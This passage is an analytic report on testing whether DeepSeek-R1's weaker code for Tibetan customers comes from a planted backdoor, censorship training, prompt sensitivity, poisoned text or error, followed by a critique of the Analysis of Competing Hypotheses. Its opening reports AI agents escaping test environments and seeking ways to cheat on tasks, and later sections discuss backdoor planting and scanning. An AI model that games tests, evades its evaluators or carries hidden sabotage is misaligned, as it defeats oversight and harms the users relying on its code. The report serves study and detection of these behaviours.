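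Chivers (2026), in *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints*, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got out of its test environment but did not try to hack anything. The answers to its test were freely available on the internet.

These incidents are good evidence that a model can contact outside systems without any government wanting it to, and that this is not limited to Chinese models. They are weaker evidence about the cause. METR concentrated on the week of the attack and did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI's technical report lists changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning among its remedies, so the company apparently thinks better training would help. The Qwen upload also looks rather different, because uploading a test string had no obvious benefit for Qwen's task, whereas OpenAI's agents worked for days towards a better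 score.

If training habits are the cause, the behaviour should depend on the kind of task, not on the customer's politics. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. A tester could therefore give Qwen solvable and impossible versions of the same task and count the unrequested network commands in each. This explanation fits the upload much better than it fits the weaker code for Tibetans, because it doesn't explain why a customer's location would matter.

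### Sensitivity to unusual wording

Small, meaningless changes to a prompt can affect the security of the code a model writes. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made random changes to programming prompts and tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one prompt, DeepSeek-Coder left out a check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder.

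Random changes did more harm than good overall in both Meta's CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. The third model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, was the least affected, so wording alone is a somewhat less likely explanation for the gaps that Booz Allen and Hirundo reported in Qwen3-Coder models. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models also write more vulnerable code as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent.

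Just describing the user to a model can also change the code it writes. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, told two models about the developer they were helping, using 18 descriptions that varied nationality, gender and experience. The correctness of Gemini 2.5 Pro's code fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better with each of the 18 descriptions than with no description. The security of the code showed no systematic pattern.

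When every description moves a model in the same direction, the cause is probably more that a description is there than what it says. This is another reason to compare a prompt about Tibet with one about another place. If R1 is only sensitive to wording, equally unusual non-political phrases should do as much harm.

### Poisoned or slanted text from outside

Anyone who can get a few hundred documents onto the public websites where developers collect training data might be able to plant a backdoor. So a backdoor in a Chinese model is not necessarily the work of a Chinese company or the Chinese state.

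Slanted text can affect a model without any hidden trigger, as Waight and colleagues showed with Chinese state news. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) found that questions in Russian can cause ideological drift even in models without explicit training in Russian. Text can shape conduct as well as opinions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI influenced how models tended to behave later.

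Training text could explain weaker code only if it connected certain customers with insecure or malicious software. This is conceivable, because hackers have targeted Tibetan and Uyghur groups for years, and security researchers' reports mention these groups alongside malicious code. Nobody appears to have tested whether such reports affect the code that models write.

If public text is the cause, the behaviour should already exist after pretraining, before the developer teaches the model to follow instructions. It should also appear in models from other companies that collected the same text, including American ones.

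### Measurement error or chance

CrowdStrike's and Hirundo's gaps are small enough that luck or grading errors could account for much of them. An experiment on censorship shows how misleading small tests can be. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared how often models censored questions about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and closely matched questions about other countries. He first used eight questions of each kind and then 32:

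| Model | Gap with 8 questions of each kind | Gap with 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | 88 points | 9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | 75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | 61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu Ernie | −50 points | 74 points |

Three apparent cases of strong political censorship almost vanished, and a real one had been hidden.

Chance can also make nationality look important when it isn't. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) had seven American and French models write more than 30 million programs under different personas, such as people with a given nationality or job. In 12 of 14 comparisons, the form of the code seemed to vary most by country. But there were fewer programs for each country, so the country averages were noisier. The researchers shuffled the results among the personas to see how much variation chance alone would produce, and the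 typical variation between countries was no larger. The study did not measure security, but the same shuffling would work on CrowdStrike's data.

Grading is another source of error, especially when a model does it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether irrelevant remarks influence models that look for vulnerabilities. With a neutral prompt, Llama 4 wrongly flagged about 91% of sound C and C++ programs. One positively worded prompt reduced this to 57%. CrowdStrike's judge was far more accurate, but even a much smaller shift would matter. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

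If the effect is an error, it should disappear when graders don't know who the customer was, or when a tester uses new tasks. If it is due to chance, repeating the test should show no gap, or a gap for different phrases.

### Tests that change the prompt

The simplest way to test for a link with China is to add subjects that are sensitive for other governments. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. R1's answers differed significantly from those of mostly Western models on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no significant difference on either set. Naseh and colleagues found R1's censorship in its weights, so Amazon's setup may have changed the answers. Testers therefore need to record both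 which model they tested and where they ran it.

The same idea works for code. A tester could use four customers and calculate:

(Tibet − Hunan) − (Catalonia − Andalusia)

Each name stands for the rate of severe flaws in code for a customer based there. Subtracting Hunan's rate removes any effect of mentioning China, and the second bracket removes the effect of mentioning a place with an independence movement. If the result is clearly above zero, mentioning Tibet raises the rate of severe flaws by more than these two effects can explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as CrowdStrike's, the tester would need about 770 independent answers per place, or about 3,100 in total. That is about a tenth of what CrowdStrike collected from each model, so the test is affordable. Several sets of places would be better than one, in case Catalonia is unusual.

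Neutral phrases provide a separate check. The tester picks phrases that are about as long and as rare as the political ones, such as "run by beekeepers" or "based in Paraguay", and ranks all of them by the number of flaws. If one political phrase comes out worst among 20, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. If the tester chose three political phrases in advance and they take the three worst places, the probability is:

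1 / (20 × 19 × 18 / 6) = 1 in 1,140

Testing the model with politically neutral phrases is a negative control for political content, and it also checks whether the model reacts to odd wording in general. A few of these phrases should describe something disreputable, such as "run by convicted fraudsters", to separate the effect of politics from the effect of a bad reputation.

A third change is to replace the programming task with another request, such as one for a recipe or a letter to a landlord, while keeping the political cue. This distinguishes a backdoor that targets code from a compliance side effect, which should make other kinds of help worse too.

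### Tests that compare models

Developers often release a model's pretrained version, called the base model, along with the finished one. DeepSeek has released the base model it used to build R1.

If the base model already writes weaker code for Tibetans, post-training didn't create the problem, and the pretraining text is the likely source. If the gap appears only in the finished model, outside web text alone doesn't explain it. A base model continues text and is poor at following instructions, so the tester would have to present each task as an unfinished program with the customer's name in a comment. The test is less useful for detecting backdoors, because someone could plant one at either stage.

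A similar comparison with the original Llama could help explain the puzzling result for R1's Llama-based relative. If the original Llama writes equally secure code for everyone, the difference must have come from the training on R1's answers. If it already writes less secure code for Tibetan customers, neither DeepSeek nor Chinese content rules can be the cause.

Comparing models from several countries shows whether a behaviour is specific to China. Frank tested 46 models for censorship and got usable results from 38. The four with gaps above 20 points were Baidu's Ernie, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meituan's model and Amazon Nova. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had little or no gap. Chinese origin makes this kind of censorship more likely, but Nova shows that it can occur without Chinese regulation, and one Chinese model, Kimi-K2, had very little of it. A single Western comparison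 model, such as the one Booz Allen used, could have been an outlier like Nova.

### Tests that change the model

The most direct test of a compliance side effect would be to create one. A research group could take an open-weight Western model and fine-tune three copies:

1. The first copy learns from censored answers about Tibet.
2. The second learns from equally evasive answers about gardening.
3. The third learns from accurate answers about Tibet.

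One test is to train three copies of a model, the first to censor Tibet, the second to evade questions about gardening, and the third on Tibet without censorship. If only the first then writes less secure code for Tibetan customers, training a model to censor a subject can make its code for people connected with that subject less secure. The second copy tests whether any training in evasion would have the same effect, and the third tests whether any training on Tibet would. Research on emergent misalignment already uses such comparisons. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a collection of training sets, includes two controls, one of secure code and one of insecure code written for teaching.

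Graham and colleagues' results show why comparing against the untouched model isn't enough. Even their deliberately balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. Without those balanced answers, they could have attributed the whole shift to the right-leaning ones.

Such an experiment would show only what can happen. To find out what did happen in a suspect model such as R1, researchers have to intervene in that model. Hirundo tried this by retraining Qwen3-Coder, but did not retrain another copy on something irrelevant for comparison. Frank used a more precise method, identifying a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies politically sensitive questions and removing it while the model was running. In most of the models he tried, the censorship stopped and the answers were mostly accurate. Removing unrelated patterns, such as one for formality, changed refusal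 rates by at most about eight points.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern for alignment with the Chinese government in versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers could suppress such a pattern while the model writes code for a Tibetan customer. If the code improves, and suppressing unrelated patterns doesn't help, the political training probably made the code worse. They would also need to check that the model still works normally. When Frank removed the political pattern from Qwen3-8B, the model confused the Tiananmen protests with Pearl Harbor.

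### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors in open-weight models and doesn't need to be given the trigger. Models tend to memorise the data used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model.

Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, but its announcement gives no figure. A tester can check any hit by putting the suspected trigger into ordinary prompts and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the tester still needs to find out whether the trigger is connected with the behaviour under investigation.

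A clean scan is harder to interpret. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when a trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code, than when it produces one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with insecure-code backdoors, meaning four or five. If that rate held generally, and nearly all clean models passed, a clean scan would divide the odds of such a backdoor by between three and six, which is useful but far from enough to rule one out.

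Six models are also a small sample, and Microsoft's tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than R1. Memorised data may be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 samples of unprompted text from a model with a known backdoor was related to the backdoor.

Testing variants of a suspected trigger doesn't settle whether a model has a backdoor either, because a backdoor can respond to a whole family of related phrases or to just one. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often still work, while similar phrases mostly failed to activate the language-switching backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

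### Fixing the plan in advance

Registering a plan stops a tester from choosing the comparisons after seeing the results. Before collecting any data, the tester publishes the tasks, phrases, main comparison, grading method and number of runs. The tester can still explore the data afterwards, but readers know which result came from the planned comparison.

A second group should then repeat the test on new tasks. Ideally, that group has no stake in the result and publishes it either way.

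### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the most likely pattern for each explanation. An unusual backdoor or an unusual training set could produce a different one.

| Explanation | Topics sensitive to other governments | Odd but neutral phrases | Stage at which it appears | Models from other countries | Most distinctive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | No effect unless they resemble the trigger | No effect | Either | Usually unaffected | The same flaw nearly every time, or a trigger that a scan recovers |
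| Compliance side effect | Much weaker effect | Little effect | Post-training | Little or no effect | Recipes and advice get worse too, most of all on heavily censored subjects |
| Habit from practice environments | No special effect | No special effect | Post-training | Similar habits | More attempts on impossible tasks |
| Sensitivity to wording | Same effect | Same effect | Either | Similar effect | Beekeepers do as badly as Tibetans |
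| Text from outside | Depends on the text | Little effect | Usually pretraining | Same effect if they used the same text | The base model already does it |
| Error or chance | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | The gap disappears with blind grading or new tasks |

The table has no row for state direction because such direction would not produce distinct behaviour. The same training examples would produce the same model whether a ministry, a company executive or a disgruntled engineer arranged for them.

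Training records could show whether anyone added such examples deliberately. A developer normally knows which data it used and can often tell who added it and when. It may also have saved copies of the model from different points in training, which would show when the behaviour first appeared. Investigators would need further evidence to connect the person who added the examples with a government, such as a written instruction, a payment, or testimony from someone who received the order.

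## How does the method of competing hypotheses work on such a claim?

Until someone runs those tests or opens the training records, readers have to weigh the explanations using public evidence. Intelligence analysts have a method for this called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a methodology specialist at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), developed it in the mid-to-late 1970s, according to Pope and Jøsang's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (2005). He published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

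Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. According to the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely, check whether the available information supports it, and stop looking if it does. They often don't notice that the same information would support other explanations equally well.

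The idea of comparing several explanations at once is much older than Heuer's written procedure for doing so. *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* traces it to T. C. Chamberlin, who wrote about it in 1897. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, a 2004 US law required structured techniques of this kind in intelligence work, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018).

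### The eight steps

1. List the possible explanations, ideally with people who see the problem differently. Heuer thought that more than seven might be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that should be visible if an explanation were true but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
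4. Refine the matrix. Reword, split or merge explanations, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would change if those items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
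8. State in advance which future findings would change the conclusion.

In the first step, Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see signs of a test that India was trying to hide.

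Sabotage through a planted backdoor belongs on the list of hypotheses, even though Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case in an advanced AI system. A competent saboteur would try to leave no evidence, and existing scanners miss some backdoors.

### Evidence that fits every explanation

Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it affects how likely the explanations are relative to one another, which means that its likelihood ratio between at least two of them is not 1. Alarming evidence may not be diagnostic. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to help a doctor tell one illness from another.

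In one alarming example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a program to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution based in Tibet. R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, read users' data in an insecure way, and described the result as following "PayPal's best practices". Without the line about Tibet, it wrote a secure program.

But R1 writes code with severe flaws about one time in five even when the prompt contains no political cue. A pair of programs like this would turn up sooner or later whether the cause was sabotage, compliance training, odd wording or luck. The most useful detail may be that the program wasn't valid PHP, the programming language it was supposed to be in. A saboteur gains little from hiding a flaw in a program that the customer has to repair before using.

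R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong are not diagnostic of why its code gets worse, either. Chinese content rules give DeepSeek a reason to train R1 to refuse, whatever causes the insecure code. If such refusals had a probability of 0.9 under every explanation, for example, every likelihood ratio would be 1, and the refusals would not favour any explanation over another.

### A matrix for the DeepSeek result

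The matrix below covers four explanations of CrowdStrike's result. "Sabotage" means someone planted the behaviour, with or without a government's involvement. A plus means the evidence is roughly what one would expect if the explanation were true, a minus means it would be surprising, and a question mark means it could be either.

| Evidence | Planted sabotage | Compliance side effect | General prompt sensitivity | Measurement error or chance |
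|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws rise from 19% to 27.2% with the Tibet prompt | + | + | + | − |
| Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all lead to weaker code | + | + | − | − |
| The Islamic State also gets weaker code | − | + | + | + |
| R1 refuses 45% of requests for Falun Gong | + | + | + | + |
| A smaller, Llama-based model shows much the same bias | + | − | + | ? |
| The rise is too small for a reliable backdoor | − | + | + | + |
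| **Number of minuses** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |

The Tibet result counts against error or chance because most errors and random variations would not produce a clear rise with this prompt. The similar results for Uyghurs and Falun Gong also count against prompt sensitivity, which should not affect political phrases in particular.

The result for the Islamic State comes from *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news coverage in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The summary lists the Islamic State alongside Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. The result counts against sabotage because hardly any customer would tell a model that they worked for the Islamic State, so a saboteur would have little reason to target such prompts. But training a model to avoid condemned groups could easily affect how it treats a terrorist organisation.

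The same pattern in the smaller model counts against a compliance side effect because Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in that model. It doesn't count against sabotage, since DeepSeek made both models and could have planted the behaviour in both. It gets a question mark for error or chance because a grader that reacts to the word "Tibet" would react to it in any model's code, but luck would rarely produce the same pattern twice.

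The refusals get a plus in every column, so step 4 removes them. A compliance side effect and prompt sensitivity then tie for first with one minus each, ahead of sabotage and of error or chance.

This ranking is fragile, as step 6 shows. If the OECD summary is wrong about the Islamic State, sabotage loses a minus and ties with the other two for first place. Prompt sensitivity's only minus comes from a cluster of results for which CrowdStrike has not published the figures, and that minus would disappear if R1 also did badly with harmless phrases.

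Step 4 also suggests separating measurement error from chance, because they predict different results. A grader that reacts to sensitive names could produce every result in the matrix, so a separate column for it would contain no minuses. Blind grading of the code CrowdStrike already has would test this explanation.

### The same case with Bayes' rule

Unlike counting minuses, Bayes' rule takes account of how likely each explanation was before the test. The figures in this example are invented, and the only evidence is the headline result, a clear rise of any size in severe flaws with the Tibet prompt.

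To use the rule with several explanations, multiply each prior by the probability of the result under that explanation, then divide by the sum of all the products. For sabotage:

(2% × 0.8) / (2% × 0.8 + 28% × 0.5 + 35% × 0.3 + 35% × 0.1) = 1.6 / 29.6 = 5.4%

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% | 5% |
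| Compliance side effect | 28% | 0.5 | 14% | 47% |
| General prompt sensitivity | 35% | 0.3 | 10.5% | 35% |
| Measurement error or chance | 35% | 0.1 | 3.5% | 12% |

Sabotage predicts the headline result better than any other explanation, and the result more than doubles the probability of sabotage. Sabotage is still the least likely of the four explanations because its prior probability was so low. Even if sabotage were certain to produce the result, its posterior probability would rise only to 6.7%. The matrix doesn't show this, because sabotage, a compliance side effect and prompt sensitivity all get a plus for that result.

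How much depends on the 2%? If the other three priors keep their proportions, the result is 2.8 times as probable under sabotage as under the alternatives taken together:

0.8 / ((28 × 0.5 + 35 × 0.3 + 35 × 0.1) / 98) = 2.8

The odds of sabotage therefore rise by a factor of 2.8, whatever the prior.

| Prior for sabotage | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 48% |
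| 50% | 74% |

Two people can agree on what CrowdStrike found and how to interpret it, yet reach probabilities of 0.3% and 74% because their priors were so far apart. Arguing about the test won't bring them closer. They need to discuss why they chose those priors, and records of similar cases are the natural place to look for a better one.

Stronger evidence can overcome a low prior. Suppose investigators then found something 100 times as probable under sabotage as under the alternatives, perhaps the same exploitable flaw in nearly every program for Tibetan customers. The probability of sabotage would rise from 5.4% to about 85%.

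However, the rise was small, which counts against sabotage. Suppose that, if there is a rise at all, the probability that it is this small is 0.1 under sabotage, 0.6 under compliance, 0.6 under prompt sensitivity, and 0.9 under error or chance. Applying the rule again reduces the probability of sabotage from 5.4% to 0.9%.

Some saboteurs might accept a weak effect to avoid detection. If half of them would, the 0.1 becomes 0.5, and the probability of sabotage falls only to 4.3%. The small rise is then only weak evidence against sabotage. It would be evidence for sabotage only if a saboteur were more likely than the other causes to produce such a small rise.

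### Does ACH throw away too much?

Mandel and colleagues object that the usual scoring ignores supporting evidence. They use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), on which only the negative scores count. If one explanation scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the second wins with a total of −1 against −2, although almost nothing supports it.

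They suspect that this rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single piece of evidence rarely disproves a claim about a particular case, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon or that someone sabotaged R1.

Heuer gave pluses little weight because it is easy to make a long list of supporting evidence for almost any explanation. He also called the count only a rough ranking and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision.

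This defence is better than it may seem, because evidence that strongly favours one explanation must be surprising under the others and so appears as minuses in their columns. But the scale stops at −2, so a leaked instruction to sabotage code for Tibetans would count no more against the other explanations than two mildly surprising test results.

### Are the priors really missing?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, point out that ACH gives no guidance on combining prior beliefs with new evidence. Its conclusions can therefore differ from those of Bayes' rule, particularly when some explanations start out much more likely than others, as when sabotage has a prior of 2% and prompt sensitivity has a prior of 35%.

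Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation. An analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concludes that the country is probably enriching uranium. But the oil industry also uses krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas would often be present even without enrichment. Before drawing a conclusion, the analyst needs to know how common krypton is in countries without an enrichment programme, and how common such programmes are.

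Part of the difficulty is that ACH doesn't define "consistent". Mandel and colleagues note that an analyst could take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, the probability of the explanation given the evidence, or only a feeling that the two fit. In the invented example, the probability of the headline result under sabotage is 80%, but the probability of sabotage given the result is 5%.

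Pope and Jøsang partly defend Heuer because they consider his instructions general enough to allow a sound interpretation. Heuer suggested that analysts could replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true, which Bayes' rule requires. He also allowed assumptions as evidence, so an analyst could add a row for the rarity of sabotage. In the ordinary matrix, however, that row would give sabotage one or two minuses whether its prior probability was 2% or 0.002%.

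### Counting the same evidence twice

ACH also gives analysts no guidance on how to divide up the evidence or handle evidence that isn't independent (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*).

The DeepSeek matrix has this problem. Its first two rows overlap, because both include the Tibet result. An analyst could reasonably merge them, or could replace them with separate rows for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The choice changes the ranking:

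| How the analyst lists the same evidence | Sabotage | Compliance | Prompt sensitivity | Error or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the matrix | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First two rows merged | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One row for each phrase | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If each phrase has its own row, the prompt-sensitivity hypothesis has no minuses left, because a model that is sensitive to wording might well stumble over any one of these phrases. Only the pattern across all three counts against this hypothesis. The error-or-chance hypothesis gets a minus for every phrase, so it drops from joint first place to last although no facts have been added.

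Bayes' rule gives analysts a way to avoid double counting, though it doesn't prevent it automatically. After using the Tibet result, they ask how probable the Uyghur result is, given both the explanation they are testing and the Tibet result. If a biased grader caused the Tibet result, a similar result for Uyghurs is likely and should add little evidence against that explanation.

### Explanations that nobody listed

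The matrix omits text from outside the company and habits learned in practice environments, though both could in principle affect a model's behaviour. Heuer acknowledged that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities, and that an analyst who never lists the correct explanation will not choose it.

Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem and can make it harder to notice, because the probabilities add up to 100% however many explanations are missing. Suppose an analyst adds outside text as an explanation with a prior of 10%, reduces the other priors by a tenth, and gives the headline result a probability of 0.5 under it. Outside text ends up at 16%, and a compliance side effect falls from 47% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about DeepSeek's training. A column for "something else" is a useful reminder that the list may be incomplete, but it is hard to say how likely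 the result would be under an unknown cause.

### Bayesian versions and their cost

Software can make the weaknesses of the count less obvious. In *ACH0*, Good, Shrager and colleagues (2004) describe a program they developed with Heuer at the Palo Alto Research Center. One of its scoring methods gives every explanation the same starting score, multiplies an explanation's score by 0.85 for each ordinary minus, and converts the results to percentages. For the DeepSeek matrix, this gives sabotage 23%, and a compliance side effect and prompt sensitivity 27% each.

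Readers could easily mistake those percentages for probabilities. Good and colleagues warn that the method is not truly Bayesian, and that overlapping evidence or missing explanations can make the results misleading. They defend ACH mainly as a practical tool that is easy to learn, leaves a record others can criticise, and doesn't require probabilities that analysts seldom have.

*Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) proposes turning the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. The analyst has to give each explanation a prior probability, and can add variables that connect related evidence. In the DeepSeek case, a variable for whether CrowdStrike's AI judge reacts to sensitive names could connect the results for Tibet, Uyghurs, Falun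 Gong and the smaller model. If blind grading ruled out this bias, the network would update the weight of all these results together. Valtorta and colleagues had not yet tested their proposal in working conditions.

Pope and Jøsang use subjective logic, a method of calculating with beliefs that represents how uncertain each one is. The analyst estimates base rates and judges how likely a piece of evidence would be if an explanation were true and if it were false. Software then calculates how diagnostic the evidence is, so the analyst doesn't have to guess that.

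Both proposals require more numbers than most people could defend for DeepSeek-R1, but a rough range is often enough. Someone who can only place the prior probability of sabotage between 0.5% and 10% can still use the invented probabilities above to calculate that the headline result raises the probability to between about 1% and 24%.

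## Does the method of competing hypotheses improve judgement?

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The US government's handbook on analytic techniques also calls it highly effective but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence. Researchers have since run several experiments. In most of them, people who used ACH judged no better than people who didn't, and in a few respects they did worse.

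### Early tests

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran one of the first comparisons between ACH and less formal methods. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he had found significant advantages for ACH, but his results were more mixed than that. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports that ACH helped his analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

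Their own experiment, which Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published in a journal under the same title, had 24 participants, all employees of a large research company. Half had experience as intelligence analysts. The participants had to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a loading error, static electricity and a firebomb that a sailor had hidden among the powder bags.

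Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the three causes after each batch. Twelve filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the other twelve did so only at the end. The experiment measured confirmation bias rather than accuracy, because nobody has established the true cause. It checked whether people who favoured a cause after one batch rated the next batch as more supportive of that cause. A correlation of 0 would mean they had no such tendency, and 1 would be the strongest possible.

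The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among people with no analytic experience, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. This apparent benefit is large, but it is based on only seven people with ACH and five without. The statistical test counted each person nine times, once for each combination of cause and batch, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 12 justifies. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no clear difference (0.30 with it and 0.18 without).

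ACH did change how people misread neutral evidence. When participants without ACH misread an item that the experimenters considered neutral, they took it as support for an explanation 78% of the time. Participants using ACH did so 52% of the time, so their errors were split almost evenly between for and against, although they made slightly more of them.

### Fifty British analysts

The test by Mandel and colleagues is the most informative because it gave real analysts a task with a correct answer. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, took part during a training course. The researchers randomly chose half to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it on the task. The others worked however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

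The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and what share of its members had each of 12 traits, such as being under 40 or having a job. The man had six of the traits and lacked the other six.

For each of the four tribes, the researchers compared an analyst's probability with the correct one, which they calculated with Bayes' rule. The analyst's error was the average of the four differences. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points.

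The gap between the groups, 4 points before rounding, has a 95% interval from −2 to 11. The study therefore doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but it suggests that any benefit is probably small. Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical spread between individuals, is 0.43, a medium-sized effect. If one analyst were picked at random from each group, the one with ACH would be less accurate about 62% of the time.

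The researchers also measured coherence, meaning whether the analysts' probabilities obeyed the rules of probability. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their total averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group, though this difference too could be due to chance. When the researchers asked only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, the same analysts gave totals close to 100%.

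ACH clearly helped the analysts recognise good evidence, but it did not help them use it. The analysts rated how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe. The correlation between these ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without, a very large effect (d = 1.59). In the untrained group, the analysts who were best at rating the traits were clearly more accurate than their colleagues, but in the ACH group they were hardly more accurate.

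Dhami and colleagues then studied what the same 50 analysts had written while they worked. Their analysis explains the earlier result but is not an independent test of ACH.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was most diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
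| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The smaller totals leave out analysts who couldn't be judged from their notes. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time.

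The untrained analysts also showed little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Only 4 of 20 relied solely on supporting evidence, compared with 1 of 25 in the ACH group, and chance could explain the difference.

### Would following the rules have helped?

Only 5 of the 25 ACH analysts ranked the tribes by contradicting evidence alone, as the training required. Most added up the evidence for and against each tribe. A defender of ACH could therefore say that the experiment tested a misapplied version of the method.

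The published details of the task make it possible to apply the method strictly. Suppose that a trait counts against a tribe if fewer than half of its members resemble the captured man in that respect. The table compares the number of minuses with two sets of probabilities, one that leaves out the tribes' sizes and the correct one:

| Tribe | Share of the population | Minuses | Probability without tribe sizes | Correct probability |
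|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

Three tribes tie for first place, although one is nearly six times as likely as another, and the second most likely tribe comes last. Giving a double minus to traits that fit 10% of a tribe or fewer doesn't break the tie, and neither does removing the traits that count against every tribe. So an analyst who followed the rules perfectly could still have ended with a tie. In the ACH group, 20 of the 25 analysts ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 3 of 16 untrained analysts.

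The task put ACH at a disadvantage because the right answer depends on the tribes' sizes. Someone who ignored the sizes but did everything else correctly would choose Acanda, the smallest tribe. ACH might have compared better if the four tribes had been the same size. But claims of sabotage resemble the task with unequal tribes, because sabotage probably has a low prior probability.

### Order, uncertain sources and the choice of questions

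People may give too much weight to whatever they read first or last, which psychologists call a serial position effect. In 2016 Martha Whitesmith tested whether ACH prevents this, using a disguised version of a real intelligence case. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, ACH reduced neither serial position effects nor confirmation bias.

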